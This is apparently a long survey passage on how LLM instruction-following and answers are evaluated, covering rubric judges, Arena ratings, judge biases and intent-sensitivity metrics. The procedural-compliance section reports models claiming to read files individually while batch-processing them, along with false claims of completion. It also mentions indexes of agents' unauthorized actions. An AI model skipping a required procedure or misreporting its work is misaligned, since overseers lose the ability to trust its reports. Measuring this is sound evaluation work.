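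The closest results for newer models come from ComplexIF's rubric tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.9%. The tasks and judges differ from those used for GPT-5, so these scores don't show that the newer models are worse. On ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 48.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.5%, so a benchmark with only one kind of check would have given a misleading picture of both models.

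### How much depends on the judge

An LLM judge can misread an answer or a criterion, so evaluators need to know how often it agrees with people. In a study by He and colleagues, experts graded answers against rubrics and gave a reason for each verdict. The researchers used the results to train a judge from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

1. In supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts, the model learned to reproduce the experts' verdicts and reasons.
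2. In reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, it gave its own reasons and verdicts, and its reward was the share of verdicts that matched the experts'.

They then compared judges on expert-graded answers they had kept out of training. They measured agreement with the experts by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge makes findings the experts did not or misses findings they made.

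| Judge | Agreement with experts (F1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 0.515 |
| Llama 4 Maverick after supervised fine-tuning | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick after reinforcement learning as well | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

Fine-tuning made Llama 4 Maverick a much better judge, but only as good as a stronger model that was just given a prompt. For an evaluator without thousands of expert verdicts, using a stronger model is probably easier. The last row also matters for AdvancedIF's own scores in the earlier table, because o3-mini judged all of them and its agreement with the experts was far from complete.

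The all-or-nothing rule magnifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge assesses 95% of criteria correctly and its errors are independent. An answer that meets all 7.44 criteria will pass only about 0.95^7.44, or 68%, of the time, because a single wrong "no" fails it. An answer that fails one criterion will pass about 4% of the time. Random errors therefore lower scores, especially for the best models, because they have the most correct answers that a judge can wrongly fail.

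Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same saved answers from each model to the rubric tasks. Programs decided about a fifth of the criteria, such as whether the answer contained an emoji, and the judges decided the rest. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of all criteria, though much of that agreement would arise by chance because most criteria are met.

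Even so, a model's score varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the highest scores, averaging 68.1% across the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 gave the lowest, averaging 61.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.7% with GPT-5.5. Someone who compared those two numbers from different reports would wrongly rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, since all three judges gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a higher score. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order.

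GPT-OSS 120B was also one of the models under test, and it scored its own answers 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average. Xu and colleagues concluded that it pulls all scores towards the middle rather than favouring itself, because it also gave Qwen3.5 4B, an unrelated model, an extra 3.9 points and marked the strongest models down. They recommend using programs to check format constraints, and using rubric scores mainly to rank models scored by the same judge.

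### Constraints on part of a document

Many requests apply a rule to only part of the answer. A user may want the summary of a report in French and the rest in English. A program that looks for French anywhere in the document can't tell whether the summary is in French. In most tasks from LIFT-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark that Goldstein and colleagues built from generated outlines, the grader checks each constraint only against the section, table or list it applies to. Programs check constraints such as the language or how often a word appears, and an LLM judge decides whether the section has the required content.

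The score is a weighted fraction in which following the outline counts for 10% and everything else, including the content requirements, counts for 90%. This weighting makes it hard to score well on formatting alone, but giving partial credit makes the scores look high beside AdvancedIF's. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the tasks with outlines. Some of these tasks have dozens of constraints, and a model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each of 40 constraints would meet them all only about 20% of the time.

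Goldstein and colleagues also wrote tasks without an outline, in which every constraint applies to the whole answer, as in most other benchmarks. These tasks have far fewer constraints, yet nearly all the strongest models did much worse on them. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.96 to 0.71, which moved it from first to fifth among the nine main models. Claude Fable 5 fell from 0.88 to 0.65, and Kimi K3 only from 0.95 to 0.84. A developer whose users draft structured documents could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on a test that applies every constraint to the whole answer.

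Goldstein and colleagues scored each section separately, so they could also keep the number of constraints in one section fixed while adding more elsewhere in the document. Each step up elsewhere lowered the score on the unchanged section by about 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. A score for the whole document would not have shown whether GPT-5 nano was failing only in the sections with more constraints.

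### Instructions about how the work is done

Some instructions specify how the model should do a task. An auditor may tell an assistant to open 50 files one at a time, because a quick pass over the whole folder could miss an irregularity. An assistant that takes a shortcut can produce the same report as one that follows the instruction, so a grader can't reliably tell from the report alone whether the assistant complied. The evidence is in the log, where the surrounding software records each file the model opened and each command it ran.

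In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) scored such logs for six models from 2024 and 2025. The models had one tool for reading a single file and another for processing files in a batch. Several of the measures are simple ratios.

- Instruction compliance is the number of files read individually divided by the total number of files.
- Delegation frequency is the number of batch calls divided by all tool calls.
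- False completion is the number of false claims to have finished divided by all such claims.
- Task accuracy is the number of deliberately planted errors that the model found divided by the number planted.

Shin also recorded how often a model claimed to follow the required procedure and how often it did so according to the log. The difference between these two rates is the compliance gap. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 said in all ten sessions that it would read the files individually but did so in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

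That experiment used 50 files and four wordings of the request, with ten sessions for each model and wording. The table shows the average percentage of files that the models read individually.

| Model | Ban on batch reading | Urgent deadline | Appeal to a senior auditor | "Check these files" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
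| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 | 0 |

The column of zeros, Shin's headline result, is weaker evidence than it seems. Shin describes the wording for that column only as "check these files". If the models had no other instruction about method, they broke no rule by using the batch tool, although they were still at fault for promising to read each file and then not doing it. When the request explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are the clearest cases of ignoring a procedure. Oddly, a deadline made every model more careful, though one might expect it to encourage shortcuts.

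The score depends on the available tools as well as the model. In another experiment, removing the batch tool raised the average share of files read individually from 0 to 74.7%. But models may not follow a procedure even when they have no shortcut. Average compliance was only 4% when the procedure was to find and mask personal data before analysing a file, a task with no batch tool, and 97% when it was to record a reason for each decision. Shin's explanation is that training rewards text that people like, and people like to see reasons. This is plausible, but the experiments compared tasks, not models trained with different rewards.

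To test whether readers needed the logs, Shin gave nine people only the text from 29 pairs of sessions. The model had followed the procedure in 15 cases, and the majority of readers recognized none of them. Guessing among the three possible labels would have got about five right, which suggests that the readers were too suspicious. LLM judges given the same text were right at most 60% of the time, compared with at least 95% for scoring from the logs.

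Shin also offers a proof that no reader of the text, human or machine, can detect the gap. Let *Y* be the text, *B* the behaviour, and *D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*] the part of the behaviour left over after the best prediction from the text. Shin concludes that no function of *Y* carries any information about *D*. The proof needs the assumption that *D* is independent of *Y*, which is very close to the conclusion. It also does not rule out useful clues in the text. A report that mentions an error planted in file 37 is good evidence that the model processed that file, though not that it read the file individually. Logs have the opposite weakness, since they show that a model opened a file but not that it used the contents.

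### Rules for coding agents

A rule to read files one at a time is easy to score by counting, but programmers have many rules that are harder to score, such as running a check after a change or reporting results in a certain form. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as coding agents, which edit files and run commands over several turns. Its 60 realistic tasks each had 25 to 35 rules, placed where a real agent would find them, such as the system prompt, a project's instruction file or the user's messages. Each model attempted every task three times.

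The grader used the logs, the changed files and the outputs to mark each rule as passed, failed or not applicable. For example, a rule about what to do when a configuration changes doesn't apply if the agent never had reason to change one. Leaving such cases out of the total keeps a model from earning credit for rules that never came up.

An agent can satisfy a rule by coincidence. For example, one that always runs the tests will pass a check for a rule telling it to run them, even if it ignored the rule. To account for this, Huang and colleagues ran nine models on tasks without the rule, then labelled the rule by whether it matched or went against what at least five of them did. Where this gave no usable result, they mostly relied on labels assigned by people. They then calculated a second score using only the rules that went against the models' usual behaviour.

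| Model | All rules | Rules against usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 |

All 12 models did worse on the second score, by 5.8 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped only 4.0 points while GPT-5.5 dropped 6.1, which put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.5 on the second score. The average drop understates the effect of rules that go against a model's usual behavior, because about half of the verdicts behind the first score also concern those rules. The models did about 12 points worse on them than on the remaining rules.

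About 77% of the failures involved a rule that required the agent to do something or reach a minimum, and about 21% involved a rule that forbade something or set a maximum. The two kinds of rule had similar failure rates (23.8% and 20.8%), so the difference is mainly because there were more rules of the first kind. A grader that checks only for forbidden actions would miss most of the failures.

Although the evidence came from the agents' actions, programs alone decided only about 13% of the verdicts. GPT-5.2 was involved in the rest, usually by majority vote over three attempts. In an earlier check with a slightly different procedure, the judge agreed with human graders 69% of the time. On a small sample of 116 verdicts, a different judge gave the same verdict only 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore don't rely on the order of models with similar scores, and their confidence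 intervals don't separate any model from the next one in the ranking. The drop on rules that go against habit is better supported, because it appears for all 12 models even when programs decide every verdict. Developers can make rules for agents easier to score by naming an action that a log records, such as running a particular command before each commit.

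## Comparing whole answers by preference

A rubric gives credit only for what its writer thought to list. Suppose two models each draft a message from Maya to her landlord. One writes "Hi Luis, my rent will be ten days late. I will pay on 11 June. Thanks, Maya". The other writes "Hi Luis, I'm sorry, but my rent will be ten days late this month. I'll pay it in full on 11 June. I hope that's all right. Thanks, Maya". Both could pass all seven questions in Maya's rubric, but most people would guess she'd rather send the one with the apology. To capture such differences, evaluators show a grader two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and count the choices over many prompts.

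### Win rates, ties and quality ratings

A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which graders prefer its answer to another model's. Evaluators with many models often compare each one with a fixed baseline, because 20 models form 190 pairs but need only 20 comparisons with an outside baseline. The baseline should be about as good as the models under test. If it is very weak, every model beats it nearly every time, and the win rates are too similar to show which models are better.

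Graders sometimes can't choose between two answers. Evaluators can exclude these ties or count each one as half a win. Under both rules, a model that wins as often as it loses gets 50%. The choice of rule can still change a ranking, as in this invented example with 100 prompts.

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties excluded | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 25 | 30 | 64% | 60% |
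| Model B | 60 | 38 | 2 | 61% | 61% |

Excluding ties shows how often a model wins when there is a noticeable difference. Counting each tie as half a win also reflects how often there is none, which is probably closer to what a user would experience after switching models.

A win rate doesn't show whether either answer was good. To measure that, evaluators can ask graders to rate each answer on its own, for example from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), though one grader's 5 may be another's 6. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) expected a similar problem when language models are the graders. They thought that changing the judge would shift individual scores more than pairwise choices, and that individual scores might miss subtle differences between two answers.

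### InstructGPT's human evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues used both kinds of grading in 2022. They hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for how well they agreed with the researchers' judgements. The contractors graded the answers to a prompt in three steps.

1. They rated each answer from 1 to 7.
2. They answered a set of yes-or-no questions about it.
3. They ranked all the answers from best to worst, with encouragement to declare ties between similar ones.

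The baseline was the 175B SFT model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and only supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues chose it because its performance was near the middle of the group. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points at 95% confidence. When GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples of good behaviour, the figure fell to 71%, plus or minus 4 points, so some of GPT-3's disadvantage came from how people prompted it. Labelers even preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the 175B GPT-3, so for these customers' prompts, fine-tuning helped more than making the model over 100 times larger.

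Labelers who had helped produce the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not helped produce it agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons. One person's judgment is weak evidence about a single answer, but the noise largely averages out over a whole test.

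The labelers' preferences also depended on their instructions. They put helpfulness first when producing training data, but in the final evaluation they usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above it. The researchers therefore trained InstructGPT on a slightly different preference from the one they tested. The instructions also covered a case much like Maya's. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the answer should not invent the detail that the user is busy but free next weekend. A labeler who followed this rule would have marked down the invented bank delay.

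The 11 yes-or-no questions covered, for example, whether the answer attempted the wrong task, met the constraints in the prompt, or gave harmful advice. InstructGPT met constraints more often than GPT-3 and attempted the wrong task less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the other problems were too rare to show a reliable difference.

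Unlike these labels, a preference reflects qualities that none of the questions cover, such as clarity and tone. It also reflects how heavily the rater weighs a broken constraint relative to an invented fact. However, the reasons for the preference can't be inferred from the 85% alone, because fewer inventions, better instruction-following and a more pleasant style could all produce the same figure.

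Graders may also weigh the qualities badly. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. It proposed comparing answers on each quality separately, which improved the judgements of language models, especially on factual accuracy, but not significantly those of crowd workers. Collecting a preference and a few specific labels for the same answers, as Ouyang and colleagues did, takes little extra work and helps evaluators investigate surprising win rates.

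### From pairwise results to ratings

When many models have met in different pairings, evaluators need a way to put them on one scale. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each model a positive number, its strength, and assumes that a model with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

The odds of winning are then *a* to *b*, and odds multiply along a chain. If model A beats model B twice for every loss, and B beats C three times for every loss, A should beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

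Leaderboards usually report ratings, which turn this multiplication into addition. By convention, a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant that is the same for every model. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the probability that the first beats the second is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

In the example, A is 120 points above B, and B is 191 above C. Real results are rarely this consistent, so a program finds the ratings that make the recorded results most probable.

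In September 2026, Arena, a public site that ranks models by its visitors' votes, listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and the small open model Gemma 3 12B at 1342. For this gap of 164 points, the formula predicts that visitors would prefer Claude Fable 5's answer with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.41)), or about 72%. They would still prefer the much smaller model's answer more than a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was one point behind Claude Fable 5, so the formula predicts a nearly even split between them. The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings. Adding 500 to every rating would change no prediction, so a rating from one leaderboard can't be compared with a rating from another.

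The Bradley-Terry model's main assumption is that one number per system is enough to predict how often one system beats another. InstructGPT's results allow a rough test of this. Against the SFT baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, and a GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of academic tasks, won 29.8%. These figures imply that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the two directly, it won 78%, plus or minus 4. For a GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another academic collection, the prediction is 88% and the result was 79%. The predicted order was right but the predicted gap was too large, perhaps because each model was better on some kinds of prompt than on others, or because the two sets of comparisons differed in their prompts or ties. A developer choosing between two models should compare them directly if possible.

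### How public arenas work now

Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets visitors send one prompt to two models and vote for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Voters judge answers to their own prompts, which is an advantage over InstructGPT's evaluation. But people often ask about things they don't know, so they may vote for a false answer that sounds confident.

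The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. A company called Arena now runs it and reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed and usually gets more. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating would be uncertain by about 22 points either way. If two models truly differed by 5 points, the stronger would win 50.7% of the time, and it would take nearly 19,000 head-to-head votes to tell them apart.

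Arena therefore gives each model a range of ranks as well as a single rank. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. For example, LMArena's published rating code, *Arena-Rank*, includes a sample of ten models from mid-2025 in which Grok 4 ranked third, with an interval from 1078 to 1108. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval was entirely above Grok 4's, but seven models' intervals, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's, extended above 1078, so Grok 4's range within this group was second to eighth.

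Votes need filtering before they are used to calculate ratings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters for heavily repeated prompts, attempts to make a model reveal its name, and people with abnormal voting patterns. Arena also corrects for voter bias. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation to keep it from distorting the ratings.

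In 2026, the site also began using measures other than votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking from July that includes factual accuracy, and an index from October that covers agents' unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. A leaderboard for agents, which started in June, uses signs such as file downloads, repeated attempts and user corrections. Its score for how well a model responds to correction originally counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after the user had pointed it out. Models therefore got no credit for being right the first time, and had more chances to score if they made more mistakes. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every reply it could judge.

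Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a public alternative to Arena that also uses the Bradley-Terry model and corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Developers have strong reasons to do well on such sites, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Arena.

Since July 2026, Arena has also published provisional ratings that need no new human votes on the model being rated. Arena trained a reward model on millions of past votes and uses it to judge a new system's answers within an hour. The reward model predicted people's votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. For systems released after its training data ended, its ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at above 0.98. It picked the better of two systems more than 90% of the time when they were over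 10 points apart.

### Using a language model as the judge

Few evaluators have millions of votes to train on, so most prompt a general-purpose language model to compare answers. A typical comparison has three steps.

1. The prompt gives the judge the user's request and two answers, labelled A and B, and asks it to explain which is better and then give a verdict of A, B or tie.
2. A program sends the same prompt again with the answers swapped.
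3. If the same answer wins both times, it gets a win. Otherwise the program records a tie.

Using a language model as the judge costs far less than hiring people, and evaluators can inspect its explanations. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices matched people's in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other, although a single percentage isn't enough to assess such agreement. GPT-4 was much worse at judging mathematics. When it compared answers to ten maths questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 3 when the prompt included a correct solution, which is an easy precaution wherever one exists.

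### Position bias

A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, so neither answer should have been much better than the other. As the judge, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%.

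Newer judges differ widely in position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups that Zheng and colleagues built. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 0.5.

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
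| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

GPT-5.4's figure of 0.083 means that one position won about 58% of the time and the other about 42%. Asking a judge the same question repeatedly in the same order won't reveal this position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated their verdicts when the order stayed the same, so their bias was consistent.

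A judge with a low average position bias may still favour the first answer on some prompts and the second on others. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had judges compare answers that contained advertising. Claude Opus 4.6, nearly unbiased on MT-Bench, changed about 30% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and GPT-5.4 changed about 21%. The direction of the bias also varies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges on average favoured the first position in all five languages covered. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order, and in 794 of them the model picked the second position both times. Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 0.041 for the same model. Evaluators should therefore measure position bias on their own task rather than rely on a published figure.

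Recording a tie whenever the two orders disagree prevents false wins but discards information. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested judges of edited images and found that Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the order was swapped, compared with 10.5% when the same order was repeated. With such a judge, most pairs would become ties, and the win rate would depend heavily on how the evaluator counts them. Showing each pair once in a random order requires half as many judgments and cancels the bias on average over a large test, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

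If the judge can give graded verdicts, evaluators can separate its preference for an answer from its preference for a position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2, when the first answer is much better, to −2, when the second is. If *q* is the judge's preference for a particular answer and *b* is its preference for the first position, the verdict should be *b* + *q* when that answer comes first and *b* − *q* when it comes second. Half the difference between the two verdicts is then *q*, and half their sum is *b*. For example, if the judge gives +2 when the answer comes first and 0 when it comes second, *q* and *b* are both 1, so the judge slightly prefers both the answer and the first position, although the usual rule would have recorded a tie.

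### Length and style

Judges may also prefer long answers even when the extra words don't help. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a rephrased copy of the list, with no new information, to the beginning of each. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark at the time, showed how much this could affect a score. It asks GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers to 805 prompts with baseline answers also written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The figures below are GPT-4 Turbo's win rates against its own ordinary answers.

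| Request | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| No request about length | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the difference between the models, the difference in length, and how hard the prompt is for the baseline. The length term levels off, so very large differences in length add little more than large ones. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probability of winning over all prompts.

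Claude 3 Opus's answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, and the correction raised its win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the correlation between the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

The estimate needs some short and some long answers from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model never gives a short answer, the formula has to extrapolate how its short answers would have fared. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) avoids some of this extrapolation by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. It also found that length affects judges largely through the amount of information in an answer, which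 a user may well want.

Recent measurements disagree about how serious length bias still is. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges (at most about 0.01). *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with people and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more. Norman and colleagues also tested both models, so the difference must come from the tasks or the method. The comparison with people seems more informative, since people often prefer longer answers too and a good judge should share that preference to the same degree. Some judges favoured longer answers slightly less than people did, including Qwen2.5-7B, for which the gap was 1.9 points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that this bias varies between model families, and warned that a correction designed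 for one developer's judge may not suit another's.

Human voters can be swayed by the same things, so Chatbot Arena needed a correction as well. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, which then ran the site, added terms for the answers' length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry calculation. The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra words count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. In the overall ranking of August 2024, the correction moved Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment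 Matter Too?*.

These corrections can also remove real differences in quality. LMSYS noted that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and the calculation can't separate a preference for the explanation from a preference for length. In August 2025, Arena went back to uncorrected ratings for search answers after finding that style affected them differently. Length is also sometimes part of the request. Maya wants fewer than 60 words, so a model that sends her 200 should lose because of its length. An evaluator can publish both the ordinary and the corrected win rates, and read some of the answers when the two rates differ. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of instruction following. Evaluators therefore still need program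 checks and rubrics alongside a win rate.

### Self-preference

A model used as a judge may favour its own answers or those of related models. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and the first Claude model gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers could not determine whether the models were biased towards their own answers. One difficulty is that a strong model may rank its own answers highly because they are good.

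*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, measures how much a model favors its own answers by comparing its ranking of each one with the rankings outside judges give the same answer. If the outside judges give an answer an average rank of 3 and the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd, the bias is one rank. An answer's quality doesn't add to the measured bias, because the outside judges rank good answers highly too.

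*AgentLens* (2026) measured this bias in two recent models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same records of both models' work as coding agents. Changing the judge moved the average score by about 4% of the full scale, but both judges preferred GPT-5.5's work overall. Half of the bias came from one very subjective criterion, pleasantness, on which 11 verdicts changed in favour of the judge's own model and none changed the other way. A bias of this size would rarely hide a large difference in quality, but it could change the result when two models are close.

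The simplest correction is to use a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. When every strong judge comes from a competing developer, evaluators can use judges from several developers and check whether the models' ranking stays the same. The *AgentLens* leaderboard uses GPT-5.4 for every comparison, which keeps its scores comparable but doesn't remove any advantage OpenAI's models may have.

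## Testing whether a model responds to the intent or to the wording

Program checks, rubrics and win rates all grade answers to fixed prompts. If Maya gets a good message, they don't show whether she would have got an equally good one after phrasing her request differently or leaving out a detail. Evaluators have to vary the request to test that. Kunievsky and Evans compare how much answers change when a request is reworded with how much they change when its meaning changes. Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, removes one part of a detailed request and checks whether the answer still fits the full request.

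### Splitting the variation in a model's answers

Kunievsky and Evans define a model as understanding a user's intent if it gives the same distribution of answers to every wording of that intent and a different distribution when the intent changes. No real model does this perfectly. To measure how close a model comes, they repeatedly ask it for numerical estimates and split the variance of its answers (their average squared distance from the mean) into three shares.

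- Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share that comes from changing what the question asks about.
- Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share that comes from changing the wording while the intent stays the same.
- Model uncertainty (MU) is the share that remains when the model answers exactly the same prompt repeatedly.

Suppose a model estimates two waiting times in minutes, and each question has two wordings that the model answers twice. The numbers are invented.

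| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a bus | 8, 12 | 12, 16 | 12 |
| Wait for a doctor | 28, 32 | 32, 36 | 32 |

The eight answers have a mean of 22 and a variance of 108. The averages for the bus and the doctor are each 10 minutes from the mean, which accounts for 10² = 100 of the variance. Within each row, the average for each wording is 2 minutes from the row's average, which accounts for 2² = 4. Each answer is 2 minutes from the average for its wording, which accounts for the last 4. Dividing each part by 108 gives IS = 0.926, AS = 0.037 and MU = 0.037. The three shares always add up to one.

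Kunievsky and Evans then combine the shares in two steps. The meaningful variability share (MVS) is the part of the systematic variation that comes from intent:

MVS = IS / (IS + AS).

The Intent Comprehension Index (ICI) is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number:

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS).

Two invented models show why the second step is necessary.

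| | IS | AS | MU | MVS | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

MVS alone would rank Model B first, because wording has so little effect on its answers. But more than three quarters of the variation in those answers is random, so a user who asks about a doctor may well get a number that would suit a question about a bus. MVS can't detect this randomness because it leaves out MU, but the index can because it also requires a high IS.

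Three of the study's real cases show what high and low scores look like.

| Model and question | IS | AS | MU | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, daily waiting time for various things | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B, monthly hours a city's social planning department spends on an activity | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bicycles crossing a bridge per hour at various times | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

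Gemma's estimates varied too much with the wording. For event coordination, some phrasings produced estimates of around 40 hours, others 60 to 80, and others many above 100. Llama 3.2 3B's estimates were instead so scattered that those for mornings, evenings and weekends were nearly indistinguishable.

### The study of five models

Kunievsky and Evans needed many questions with the same meaning but different wording. Such questions are hard even for people to write, so they used translation to produce them.

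1. GPT-4.1 wrote questions with a gap, such as one about the average shelf life of an item in an American grocery store, and 12 ways to fill each gap, such as milk, eggs and lettuce. Each filling counts as a separate intent.
2. GPT-4.1 translated each question through two randomly chosen languages and back into English. At least one of the two was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, whose structure is far from that of English.
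3. GPT-4.1 compared each result with the original, and the researchers discarded those whose meaning or speaker had changed. From 500 paraphrases per question, a program chose 10 that differed greatly from one another.
4. Each model answered every combination of intent and paraphrase 25 times, and GPT-4.1-mini extracted the number from each answer.

The main text mentions 24 questions across five domains (transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning), while the appendix gives 24 for each domain. The appendix must be right, because 120 questions would produce up to 120 × 12 × 10 × 25 = 360,000 answers per model, close to the reported average of 354,499, while 24 questions would produce at most 72,000. The five models gave 1,772,492 usable answers in total.

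IS was about 20% for the two small Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and about 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemma 3 models (12 and 27 billion). The smaller Gemma did about as well as Llama 3.3 70B, so size alone did not determine IS. The three larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so the small models had the higher MVS, as in the invented example. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Kunievsky and Evans leave newer reasoning models to future work.

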